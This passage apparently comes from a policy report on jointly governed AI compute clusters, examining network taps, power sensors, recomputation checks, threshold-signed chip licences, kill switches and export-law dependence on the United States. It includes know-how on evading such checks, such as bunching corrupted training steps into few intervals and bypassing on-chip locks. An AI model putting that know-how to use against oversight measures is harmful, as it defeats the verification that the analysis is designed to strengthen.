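A gateway can monitor only data that crosses the cluster's boundary. To see what the chips send one another, the owners could install network taps, devices that copy passing data, between the servers. Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides agree on one simple, open design for the taps, watch them being made and take apart a random sample. The jointly designed security chip described earlier could serve as such a tap.

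The taps would produce too much data to store in full. Each would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on where it sat. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight accelerators and one tap per server, even the slowest rate would fill 1,250 drives a second. The taps would have to keep a small random sample or analyse the data as it passed.

Taps between individual accelerators would reveal more, but Nvidia's connections between them are proprietary, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor. Installing taps there would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Encrypted traffic would also reveal little, so the owners would have to share the keys with the analysts' machines or leave this traffic unencrypted.

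Baker and colleagues also list analyzing the traffic as an unsolved problem. Nobody yet knows how to prove from a sample of traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. For now, taps would be most useful for spotting crude anomalies, such as an accelerator contacting a machine that its workload doesn't involve.

Power sensors avoid some of these problems. Malicious firmware could falsify a chip's activity reports, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that readings from a separate sensor never pass through the suspect hardware or software. The paper derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is possible at a given power reading.

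That limit can be loose because power use is an imperfect guide to the work a chip is doing. An accelerator may use from under 1% to about 90% of its theoretical capacity, and the energy per calculation depends on the type of calculation, the number format and the temperature. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Researchers have begun to test how much they can learn from such readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 accelerator to check whether its work matches what the operator declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies readings from a single meter for a whole data centre. It assumes that the power supplies and any energy storage between the chips and the meter pass the signal on unchanged, but batteries could smooth out the pattern.

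The methods in both papers look for large hidden workloads, the main worry when a rival might break a treaty. A supplier's backdoor could be far smaller, like the experimental one that added 0.07% to a test device's power use. A power sensor would probably miss a circuit that copied a key, though it should quickly show that thousands of accelerators had slowed down or stopped.

The members might disagree on who should make the monitoring chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest attaching two security processors to an accelerator, each designed and made by a different group of countries. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) had already proposed building cryptographic hardware from untrusted components.

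Two processors would make it hard for either maker to falsify a result, but either maker could stop the accelerator by making its own processor disagree. Owners who mainly feared a shutdown would do better to have a mismatch raise an alarm without stopping the accelerator.

### Repeating part of the work

Taps and sensors show little about whether the chips are calculating correctly. The owners could check this by repeating some of the work on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that they secure together. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the side doing the checking supplies and runs the machines, while the side whose secrets are at stake guards the building and controls what leaves it.

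Training a model takes many steps, each of which adjusts it slightly. The main cluster would save the model's state before and after each step. The owners would choose some steps at random, repeat them on the trusted cluster with the same data and compare the results. They must choose only after the main cluster has saved its results, because a backdoor that could detect in advance which steps will be checked might stay dormant during them.

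The formula for sampling chips also applies to steps. Rechecking 1% of steps gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 corrupted steps. The table shows how quickly that chance falls when fewer steps are corrupted.

| Corrupted steps | 1% rechecked | 5% rechecked | 10% rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | 96% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
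| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the owners can check any single step. Saving a large model after every step would take a lot of storage, so they might save it every 100 steps and replay whole intervals. A saboteur could then put all 300 corrupted steps into three intervals, and replaying 1% of intervals would have only a 3% chance of catching any of them.

The same method works for a finished model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding a problem that affected one answer in 1,000, however many answers the cluster produced. If the backdoor changed one answer in a million, the owners would need about three million checks for similar odds.

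### Which chips should do the checking?

If the owners use identical chips in the trusted cluster, the results are easy to compare, but the chips may contain the same backdoor. Chips from another maker probably don't contain it, but they give slightly different answers even when both kinds are working properly, which makes comparison harder.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared identical machines from a cloud company, 15 healthy and 15 faulty, with the order of every calculation fixed. The healthy machines all gave exactly the same results, so any difference on another machine meant that it had made an error. Owners could use this method, which destroys no chips, to find accelerators that someone had altered in transit. It would not expose a backdoor that gave the same wrong answer on every chip.

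Chips from different makers give different results for the same calculation because they round numbers and add them in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101 after rounding. Accelerators add billions of numbers, and each maker's circuits add them in a different order.

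*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models running on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI210. For a model with 8 billion parameters, only about 9% of the output values matched exactly. The paper traced one source of the difference to the chips' built-in instructions for multiplying tables of numbers, which ordinary software settings do not control. Adding the numbers one at a time in a fixed order instead made all 15,552 values in the test match, but it gives up the fast instructions that people buy accelerators for.

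More precise arithmetic helped only partly. When the AMD chip used a more precise number format, one measure of the difference fell by 43%, but only 11% of the values matched exactly. On another model, the same measure rose by 11%.

If the owners only want to check a finished model, they can convert it to whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the chips have compatible ways of handling numbers that grow too large. Baker and colleagues think this and a few other changes would make exact checks feasible between chips from different makers. Training is harder to check this way because it normally relies on fractions.

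Another approach is to accept small differences between results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much rounding normally changes the result of each operation and set limits accordingly. If two results differ by more than the limit, the system repeatedly divides the calculation until it finds the single operation responsible. In tests on four models, attackers who tried to stay within the measured limits never changed the outcome. With looser limits based on the theoretical worst case, they succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on one model.

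All four types of GPU in those tests came from Nvidia, so comparing chips from different makers would need new limits. The tests also covered only finished models. During training, each step builds on the one before, so an error small enough to pass a check could affect every later step.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gave identical results for the tested layers of language models on three generations of Nvidia chips. Owners could therefore check the results of new accelerators against those of older ones, although Nvidia could have put the same backdoor in all three generations.

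If no suitable chips were available, the owners could simulate the accelerator in software on hardware they trusted. An expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip. At that rate, simulating even 1% of the work would cost 100 times as much as the original run.

### Errors in the right place

A saboteur might need to corrupt only a few training steps. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into different parts of two small language models during training. They tracked the loss, a measure of the model's mistakes that engineers use to monitor its progress. Errors in most parts of the main calculation caused a visible jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the part that calculates which earlier words matter to the current one barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage.

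Xia and colleagues corrupted 1% of the steps in each run, roughly eight to ten steps. Rechecking a random 1% of steps would have only about a 10% chance of catching even one of ten corrupted steps. But the errors made the models somewhat worse without giving anyone control over them. A frontier model is also thousands of times larger than these models and might recover more easily.

Their remedy is to calculate the vulnerable part twice at every step and monitor the rest more lightly. This works against accidental faults, which rarely repeat in the same way, but a backdoor might produce the same error both times. To catch that, the owners would have to run the second calculation on a different kind of chip, which would bring back the rounding problem.

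Sabotage could also be mistaken for accidental faults. Google estimated that hidden calculation errors would affect its Gemini training every week or two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that such errors can look like harmless rounding noise. Owners who found a bad training step could repeat it on the same chip. If the error came back every time, they would have more reason to suspect a backdoor, though a permanent defect could also cause this.

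### Freezing the firmware

The owners could also review one version of the firmware together and refuse to install any other. This would protect them from a harmful update, but not from anything the reviewers missed or from a backdoor in the circuits.

The drawback is that known flaws would remain unpatched. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024, about one a week, in the security technologies of Intel's and AMD's processors. These technologies are supposed to keep one member's secrets from another member's staff. An air gap would keep most outside hackers from reaching the flaws, but it wouldn't stop the data centre's staff, who would already be inside it.

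A better policy would be to review each update and install only those that fix a flaw someone could exploit inside the cluster. The members would need a standing team that could work quickly, and the supplier would have to share the source code. The members would also have to repeat the review for new chips, because even replacements of the same model might arrive with fuses already burnt to block the version they had approved.

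### The price of distrust

The table lists the known costs. The hardware figure for rechecking assumes that the cluster has 100,000 accelerators and that the chips used for checking are equally fast and cost $25,000 each.

| Measure | Extra hardware or work | Effect on speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A demonstration device would take a small team a few months | About 10 milliseconds' delay in one example | Cankaya and colleagues |
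| Network taps | One or more per server; no price given | No figure given | Baker and colleagues |
| Power sensors | From a few meters to one per accelerator; no price given | Probably none | Baker and colleagues |
| Two security processors instead of one | Overhead might rise from 5% to 10% | No figure given | Aarne and Petrie |
| Rechecking 1% of the work | 1,000 accelerators, or $25 million | Little on the main cluster | Calculated here |
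| More precise arithmetic on the checking chips | 2 to 2.6 times the memory for an 8-billion-parameter model | 1.3 to 3.15 times as long | Fuadi and colleagues |
| Checking within rounding limits | A checker with computing power comparable to the original | 0.3% slower | Yao and colleagues |
| Calculating vulnerable parts twice | None | 1.65% to 6.76% slower | Xia and colleagues |

Rechecking looks affordable next to the $2.5 billion the accelerators would cost. Even if the checking chips took 3.15 times as long as the accelerators, the owners would need only about 3,150 of them, at a cost of $79 million. The research would probably cost more. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no attention, and Scher and Thiergart list jointly trusted data centres among the projects that must start early.

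Monitoring would not restore chips that a supplier had switched off. If a hidden timer stopped every accelerator in the main cluster, the sensors would detect the drop in power use at once, and an investigation might eventually identify the cause. Spares of the same design would probably stop too. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips from another maker might survive and could run existing models for a few important users, but it would have about 1% of the original capacity. To restore the rest, the owners would have to buy new accelerators from a willing supplier.

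## Could the members share control of the hardware?

A control that lets one member switch off the cluster threatens the others, but a shared control that no member could use alone could protect them. Suppose the United States seized the American half of a joint cluster just as the cluster's models became decisive. Its partners could hardly retake the buildings, but if the accelerators could not run without the partners' permission, the US government would gain much less from the seizure.

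### Keys that no member holds alone

Threshold signing lets any *k* of *n* members produce a valid signature, while fewer than *k* cannot. A chip can enforce this in two ways. In the simpler one, each member has its own signing key, and the chip stores all the members' public keys and checks that at least *k* signatures are valid. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that does this for firmware. In the other, the members hold pieces of a single key, and the chip checks one ordinary signature, which doesn't reveal who took part.

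In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret. Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover the number 7. They draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and rises by 3 with each step, so its heights at steps one, two and three are 10, 13 and 16. Each member keeps one height. Any two heights determine the line and reveal the 7, but a single height is consistent with any starting number. To require six of nine members, they would use a curve that takes six points to determine. With modern threshold signatures, members can sign using their pieces of a key without ever assembling it.

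If firmware needed six signatures out of nine, Nvidia and the US government could not install an update with a hidden speed limit by themselves. The other members still couldn't make Nvidia write a repair. The same method works for licences that expire. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) already allowed for more than one regulator's key in its licensing design.

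The threshold can vary with the decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. An update could also change the list of signers, as the members would need to do whenever a country joined or left.

A later design, from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would make the list permanent by fixing the public numbers in the chip's circuits. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small locks, each of which blocks a simple, essential operation, such as an addition, unless the lock has received a recent licence. Ten thousand locks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. To use the chip without permission, a thief would have to defeat most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. But if each country had its own permanent number, a member that left the project would keep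 its vote for the life of the chips. A single shared key would avoid this, because the remaining members could divide it again and destroy the old pieces.

### Good enough for one state, or for rivals

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a broader plan for controls that several states could share. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains one or more accelerators and a "guarantee processor". Everything entering or leaving an accelerator passes through this processor, which can encrypt data, record what the accelerator did and block work that breaks a set of rules. Either the chip's owner alone or "a quorum of states" could have the power to change those rules, depending on who holds the keys.

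If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, it erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the accelerator, for example by discharging a capacitor through it or igniting a reactive material on its surface. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish controls that enforce one state's export rules from controls that rivals could trust. The first kind "need not be internationally trustworthy", so the United States could, for instance, keep the design of an anti-smuggling control secret and hold the only key. For rivals to trust a control, its makers would have to publish the design, justify each choice to foreign experts and let staff from several countries watch the factory. A commercial security module would probably not be good enough, because companies face weaker attackers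 and hurry to release new chips.

The owners of a joint cluster are allies, so they might accept less proof than rivals would. But they would still need much more than an export control provides, because the state that writes the export rules is the one they most need protection from.

Petrie and colleagues expect the technology to develop in stages. Companies would first build it to protect their models and comply with American export controls, and governments would later open it to international review. This is a practical way to pay for the engineering, but it could leave the other members with hardware that only an American key can control at first. The United States would then have to sign the update that gave them a share of control. The other members would be safer if the question of who holds the keys were settled before the first chips arrived.

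They would also have to start early. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones at the frontier, counting from when a designer starts work. Adding the mechanism to existing machines might take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

### Kill switches and split weights

Forethought wants shared controls mainly to stop the United States from taking over the data centres after the project creates AGI. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that decrypting a model would require two-thirds of them (six of nine). Forethought qualifies the proposal with "if technically feasible", and its draft treaty doesn't mention either safeguard.

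Decryption would require six founders regardless of equity, so America's 52% stake would give it no more say than New Zealand. The United States would still need only five partners, which could be the other four Five Eyes countries and one more founder.

A kill switch that relied on a remote command would probably fail against a seizure, because the host could cut the cable first. Petrie and colleagues argue that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires, since whoever holds a chip can block any shutdown signal. To protect themselves from an American takeover, the other members would therefore have to accept offline licensing, the control they would have most reason to fear if the United States ran it alone.

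The licence period determines how long a seized data centre keeps running. Ninety days might be far too long during an "intelligence explosion". Petrie suggests a period of days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences in by hand. In his design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the members would have to sign again after every blackout.

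Splitting control of the weights works well while a model is stored. Each founder could keep a complete encrypted copy but only a piece of the key, so the United States could neither read the model alone nor deprive the others of it by deleting its own copy. But a model has to be decrypted to run. Once six founders had approved decryption, the host's staff would have physical access to machines containing the usable weights. The founders would therefore have to release the key only to sealed machines that erase it when someone tampers with them.

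Neither safeguard can make a machine run. The host can always turn off the power, and the supplier can still withhold new chips. But shared licences would let the other members threaten to retaliate. If Washington stopped deliveries to the Dutch site, the other members could stop renewing licences for the American one. Aarne and Petrie see a mutual veto mainly as a bargaining tool that states falling behind could use to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

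### How many members should it take?

Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance a year of wrongly using its switch, perhaps because of bad intelligence, a stolen key or a reckless new government. If any one of them can stop the cluster alone, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is:

1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%

If a stop needs *k* members and their errors are independent, the chance is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to 9, of:

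C(9, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(9 − i)

Here C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* members from nine. Requiring six members reduces the chance of a wrongful stop to about one in 200 million a year, but it also lets any four members block a justified stop. The last column of the table shows how often a justified stop would be blocked if each member had a 70% chance of supporting it.

| Members needed to stop the cluster | Wrongful stop in a given year | Members who can block a stop | Chance that a justified stop fails |
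|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 9 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 8 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 7 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 6 | 2.5% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 5 | 10% |
| 6 | Under 0.0001% | 4 | 27% |

These failure rates are too low for the case that worries Forethought, a seizure by the United States, because the United States would not vote to stop itself. Six of the other eight members would have to vote for a stop, and a justified stop would fail 45% of the time. If four votes were enough, it would fail 6% of the time.

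The independence assumption is also doubtful because the Five Eyes countries share intelligence, so one false report could mislead all five. If that happened in 1% of years, a threshold of four would allow a wrongful stop about once a century, instead of once in about 54,000 years. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring at least one of the four members in favour to come from outside the Five Eyes.

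If licences expire, the cluster keeps running only when enough members sign each renewal. If six of the nine members must sign, any four can stop the cluster by refusing. The two-thirds rule that Forethought proposes for decrypting weights would therefore be a sensible compromise for licences too. The drawback is that a member who can't be reached counts as refusing.

Petrie and colleagues also mention a version in which a licence from any one government is enough. That would prevent a hostile majority from disabling one country's chips, but it would not protect against a seizure, because the United States could sign its own licences.

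Requiring everyone's signature would create the opposite problem. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states must all sign each new version of the firmware, which expires after perhaps three months. If the states disagree about the new version, a majority can extend the old one. Without that option, one state could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. It would have even more reason to refuse if it had found a way around the lock on its own chips, because only the other states' chips would stop. In a joint cluster, the supplier is the member most likely to know of one.

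Letting a single state extend the old version would also be risky, because that state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping its own machines on the old ones.

A fallback mode would make mistakes less harmful. When a licence expired, the chips could continue to run approved models or work in small groups, but not train a frontier model. The members might then accept a lower threshold for stopping, since hospitals and ministries could keep using their existing models. Aarne and Petrie warn that the fallback would be hard to build. Nobody could force an owner to update it, so any loophole might remain for the life of the chip.

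Sharing a key also creates a new way to lose it. If decryption takes six pieces out of nine, losing any four would lock the model permanently. The founders would need to back up their pieces, but each backup could also be stolen.

### Could the maker bypass the lock?

Joint keys give the founders little control if the accelerator's designer can bypass them. Nvidia could do so by hiding another public number in the circuits, or a command that resets the allowance. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of chips, but inspection is weakest against a dishonest designer.

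The founders would do better to put the lock outside the accelerator, in a guarantee processor on its only data path. That design doesn't depend on the accelerator's internals being trustworthy, and Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could serve as the processor. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers instead of two. The device could then follow whichever two agreed, so one maker could no longer stop the accelerator by disagreeing. Nvidia could still make its accelerators fail, but a secret command to unlock them would be much less useful, because their data would still have to pass through the other processors.

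### Would shut-off functions invite attackers?

In August 2025, Nvidia warned that hackers would exploit kill switches and called a built-in switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It cited as a historical example the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s designed to let the government decipher calls.

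Threshold signing, which splits a signing key among the members, is part of the answer. The locks in Petrie's main design contain only public numbers, so a hacker who took one apart would find no secret. A thief with five pieces of a six-piece key could sign nothing. The Clipper Chip's keys were also split, but agencies of the same government held both halves, so the split did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government. Dividing a key among nine countries offers more protection, provided they don't all store their pieces on the same brand of American equipment.

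The objection is much stronger when the attacker wants to stop the cluster. If renewals need six signatures, a hacker who kept four members' signing offices offline until the licences expired would shut down every site. Longer licences would give the members more time to recover, but would also give a government that seized a data centre more time to use it.

Locks could also disable chips by accident. A chip with thousands of locks is hard to unlock illegally because nearly all of them must work, but for the same reason one faulty lock can spoil the chip's calculations. If each of 10,000 locks had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming each year, about 1% of the chips would fail annually. That would be tolerable, but a design error could jam every chip at once, and the owners could not repair the circuits with an update.

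### Who gains from controls on chips?

Vipra argues in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* that such controls would entrench American dominance. The US government could impose them on everyone as a condition of export, and governments and companies would then find new uses for them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) favour research on the controls, but their paper *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives some support to this fear. It suggests that a company such as Nvidia could use the controls to stop customers from training AI on cheaper gaming cards, which would protect its profits without making anyone safer.

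Joint keys would weaken Vipra's objection for the project's members, because the United States could not change the rules alone. The keys would not help countries outside the project, which might face nine governments with power over their chips instead of one. Aarne and Petrie propose giving smaller states a collective vote, though a country that disagreed with its group would still have no veto.

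Vipra also points out that nobody could verify that the United States was not making other chips without the controls. This is a serious problem for a kill switch, because five American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. If the US government seized a model from the joint cluster, it could run the model on those companies' machines even if the cluster were locked. Forethought's ban on outside frontier training would not prevent this, because it does not cover running a stolen model and the members might not be able to enforce it. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any agreement by producing unrestricted ones.

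Finally, she argues that trust has to come before an agreement, and that imposing controls on other countries destroys it. Allies who negotiated a joint project would start with more trust than the United States and China have. But they might lose it if the United States first imposed the controls as an export condition and only later offered to share the keys.

### What the host could do with the machines

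A government that seized a data centre would have the machines, good laboratories and no need for secrecy. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues also list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge.

The effort needed to unlock each device matters because the host would have to unlock so many. If the American half contained 50,000 accelerators and 100 teams could each unlock one a day, the work would take 500 days. Petrie's locks are meant to make it even slower, since the circuits in advanced chips are too small for most circuit-editing tools to change reliably. The host would also destroy some chips while learning. A 500-day delay would be valuable when rivals' computing power more than doubles in a year.

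Strong enclosures would make ordinary repairs harder. If 9% of accelerators failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose six or seven a year. The owners would have to install spare accelerators at the start or open the racks under supervision. Opening the racks would give the host's engineers a regular excuse to handle the hardware.

The weights are harder to protect than the machines. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a model. A host that did this could then run the model on computers that have no lock. The danger would be greatest in the United States, which would have both the private data centres to run a stolen model and the legal power to demand help from the accelerators' designer. The Dutch government would have neither if it seized the machines.

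The founders could limit the risk by decrypting their most valuable models only at sites outside the United States. But the US government might then refuse to join, because it would be paying for more than half of a project whose best models it could not run on US soil.

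## Would buying from several suppliers remove the dependence?

Shared keys limit what a supplier can do with chips it has already delivered, but they can't make it deliver more, so the owners need someone else to buy from. A second supplier helps a great deal, but much less if it needs permission to sell from the same government that licenses the first.

### Two brands, one licence

In the earlier bargaining example, one supplier faced two interchangeable funders and got two-thirds of the gain. If a second, equally good supplier appears, the project needs one of the two suppliers and one of the two funders. All four parties are then in the same position, so the Shapley value gives each a quarter of the gain.

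Now suppose that both suppliers need a licence from the same government. Five parties can join in any order, and the government is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth. It completes the project only if a supplier and a funder have already joined. That is impossible if it comes first or second, and certain if it comes fourth or fifth. If it comes third, two of the other four parties are already in, and four of the six possible pairs contain one supplier and one funder. The government's share is therefore:

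(0 + 0 + 4/6 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 8/15

The two suppliers and two funders split the remaining 7/15 equally, so each gets 7/60. The table shows shares in billions of dollars, calculated the same way, for a cluster worth $60 billion more than it costs.

| Arrangement | Licensing government | First supplier | Second supplier | Each funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, no licence needed | – | 40 | – | 10 |
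| Two suppliers, no licence needed | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| One supplier, which needs a licence | 25 | 25 | – | 5 |
| Two suppliers, both need a licence | 32 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Two suppliers, only the first needs a licence | 7 | 7 | 22 | 12 |

If AMD joined Nvidia as a supplier under American licensing, Nvidia would lose $18 billion. The US government and AMD would each gain $7 billion of that, and the two funders together would gain only $4 billion. Competition between American suppliers would thus strengthen the government that licenses them both. A supplier outside the licence would cut the government's share from $32 billion to $7 billion, but would take $22 billion itself. The funders would be better off, but they would have a new partner to worry about.

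The model assumes that either supplier could fill the whole order. If both have full order books and the owners need all the chips from both, each supplier is indispensable and the owners are weaker than before. A supplier is therefore a real alternative only if it has spare capacity, which TSMC currently lacks for AI chips.

A second supplier would reduce the effect of a cut-off even if it had no spare capacity. Suppose a cluster and its rivals normally grow 2.6-fold a year, and the cluster buys half its new chips from each of two suppliers. If one stopped delivering, the cluster's size relative to its rivals would fall to 69% of its initial level after one year and 57% after two, ignoring failed chips. If it had only one supplier and that supplier stopped delivering, it would fall to 38% and then 15%.

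### American law on foreign chips

The US government can require licences even for chips that no American company designed or made. It does this through the foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, has a separate test for advanced computing, which works in three steps:

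1. The product must be on the American list of advanced computing items, which includes accelerators above certain performance levels.
2. Its maker must have used listed American technology or software directly, or made it in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself a product of such technology. The equipment may come from another country, and testing machines count.
3. The exporter must know that the product is going to a covered destination.

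The third step used to limit the test mainly to China, Russia and other countries under special controls. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) extended the test to "any location worldwide". The government has since rescinded most of that rule but, as Morrison Foerster points out, kept the worldwide scope.

Rebellions, a Korean start-up, unveiled an accelerator in 2025. Samsung makes both the chip and its high-bandwidth memory, so a Dutch data centre could buy an accelerator designed and made in South Korea. But that accelerator would almost certainly fall under the second step, because two American firms dominate chip design software and American companies are among the leaders in the machines that deposit, etch and measure a chip's layers (Harithas, 2025, *Wired for Resilience*). No leading-edge plant is known to operate without such machines.

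American export law can cover a chip without requiring a licence for it. Samsung could normally send that accelerator to the Netherlands today without one. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add any country to the list of those that require licences, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If the Secretary added the Netherlands, the Korean chip and the Nvidia chip would both need an American licence from the same day, so buying from Samsung would not give the owners an independent second source.

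An ally has some reason to take this possibility seriously. In 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would be only for American firms (Calcara and Meyers, 2026, *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*). He did not apply this restriction to allies, which have kept buying the chips, but doing so would have required no new law.

The same November 2026 rule also affects which customers a foreign foundry can serve. When a foundry makes an advanced chip for a designer that the US government has not approved, it must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator. The rule removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer is based. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이형두, 2026) reported fears that this would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

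Foreign companies generally obey these rules because they need American machines, software and customers. In 2020, the United States used another version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC complied. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would use the rule to push allies into matching American limits on chipmaking equipment.

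The broadest versions of the rule, which cover ordinary consumer goods sold to blacklisted companies, are hard to justify under international law. The version for advanced computing is easier to defend because it covers only products that the government has identified as sensitive. The cluster's other members would struggle to find a court that could quickly overturn any version.

### Alternatives at each layer

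The table shows how much the main alternatives would reduce the cluster's dependence on the United States and on Taiwan.

| Layer | Alternative | Less dependence on the United States? | Less dependence on Taiwan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | No | No, because they rely on TSMC |
| Accelerators | Huawei (China) | Yes, with a risk of American penalties | Yes, if SMIC makes the chips |
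| Fabrication | Samsung (South Korea) | No | Yes |
| Fabrication | Intel (US) | No | Yes |
| Fabrication | Rapidus (Japan), once in production | No | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea) | A little | Already outside Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | None | – | – |
| Design software | Siemens EDA (German parent) | A little at most | Already outside Taiwan |

Splitting the cluster between Nvidia and AMD, like switching to Google, would leave it as dependent on the US government and TSMC as before. But neither Nvidia nor AMD could then block every repair or sign harmful firmware for every chip, which would help the owners in a commercial dispute.

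Huawei is the only large supplier whose government would not enforce American export law, but using its chips carries a legal risk. Calcara and Meyers note that US government guidance from May 2025 warned that Huawei's main AI chips, the Ascend accelerators, were probably designed or made using American technology without the required licence. According to the guidance, anyone who uses them might also be breaking American law. Buying from Huawei would also replace dependence on an ally with dependence on China, which few of Forethought's nine founders would want.

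The owners have better alternatives to Taiwan. Samsung already makes advanced chips, and in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI chips in Texas. Intel also has advanced factories, but the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025, so using Intel would replace dependence on Taiwan with more dependence on the United States. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, plans to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027 with technology licensed from IBM, an American company.

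Engineers moving a chip from TSMC to Samsung have to redo much of the physical design and test it again, because each foundry has its own manufacturing rules and ready-made cells. The owners would have to pay for this work before a crisis, and Nvidia would have to agree to do it for its own chips.

High-bandwidth memory has three suppliers in two countries, but the US government has already shown that it can control sales by the Korean ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, so Chinese accelerator designers can no longer buy the latest products from SK hynix or Samsung.

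ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, so the owners have no alternative. This monopoly is less of a threat to a project that includes the Netherlands, but the United States also has influence over the supply of these machines. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources. Calcara and Meyers also describe American pressure on the Dutch government to stop exports to China and on other European countries to restrict components.

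Siemens EDA is based in Oregon, and having a German parent did not exempt it from US export restrictions. In May 2025, the US government told Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence to stop supplying chip design software to China without a licence. All three complied until the government lifted the restriction in early July.

### China's attempt to replace Nvidia

China is the largest real test of whether a country can replace Nvidia. TSMC made Huawei's early Ascend accelerators. After losing access to TSMC in 2020, Huawei had to turn to SMIC, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

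Huawei has gained a large share of the Chinese market. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei leader Eric Xu said Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, although Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share there are hard to gather. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a projection that Ascend will hold roughly 60% of the Chinese market by the end of 2026. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, also expected Cambricon, another Chinese designer, to gain share.

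These sales are weak evidence of how Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's, because American rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and in 2025 Beijing told large technology companies to stop buying two of the weaker ones.

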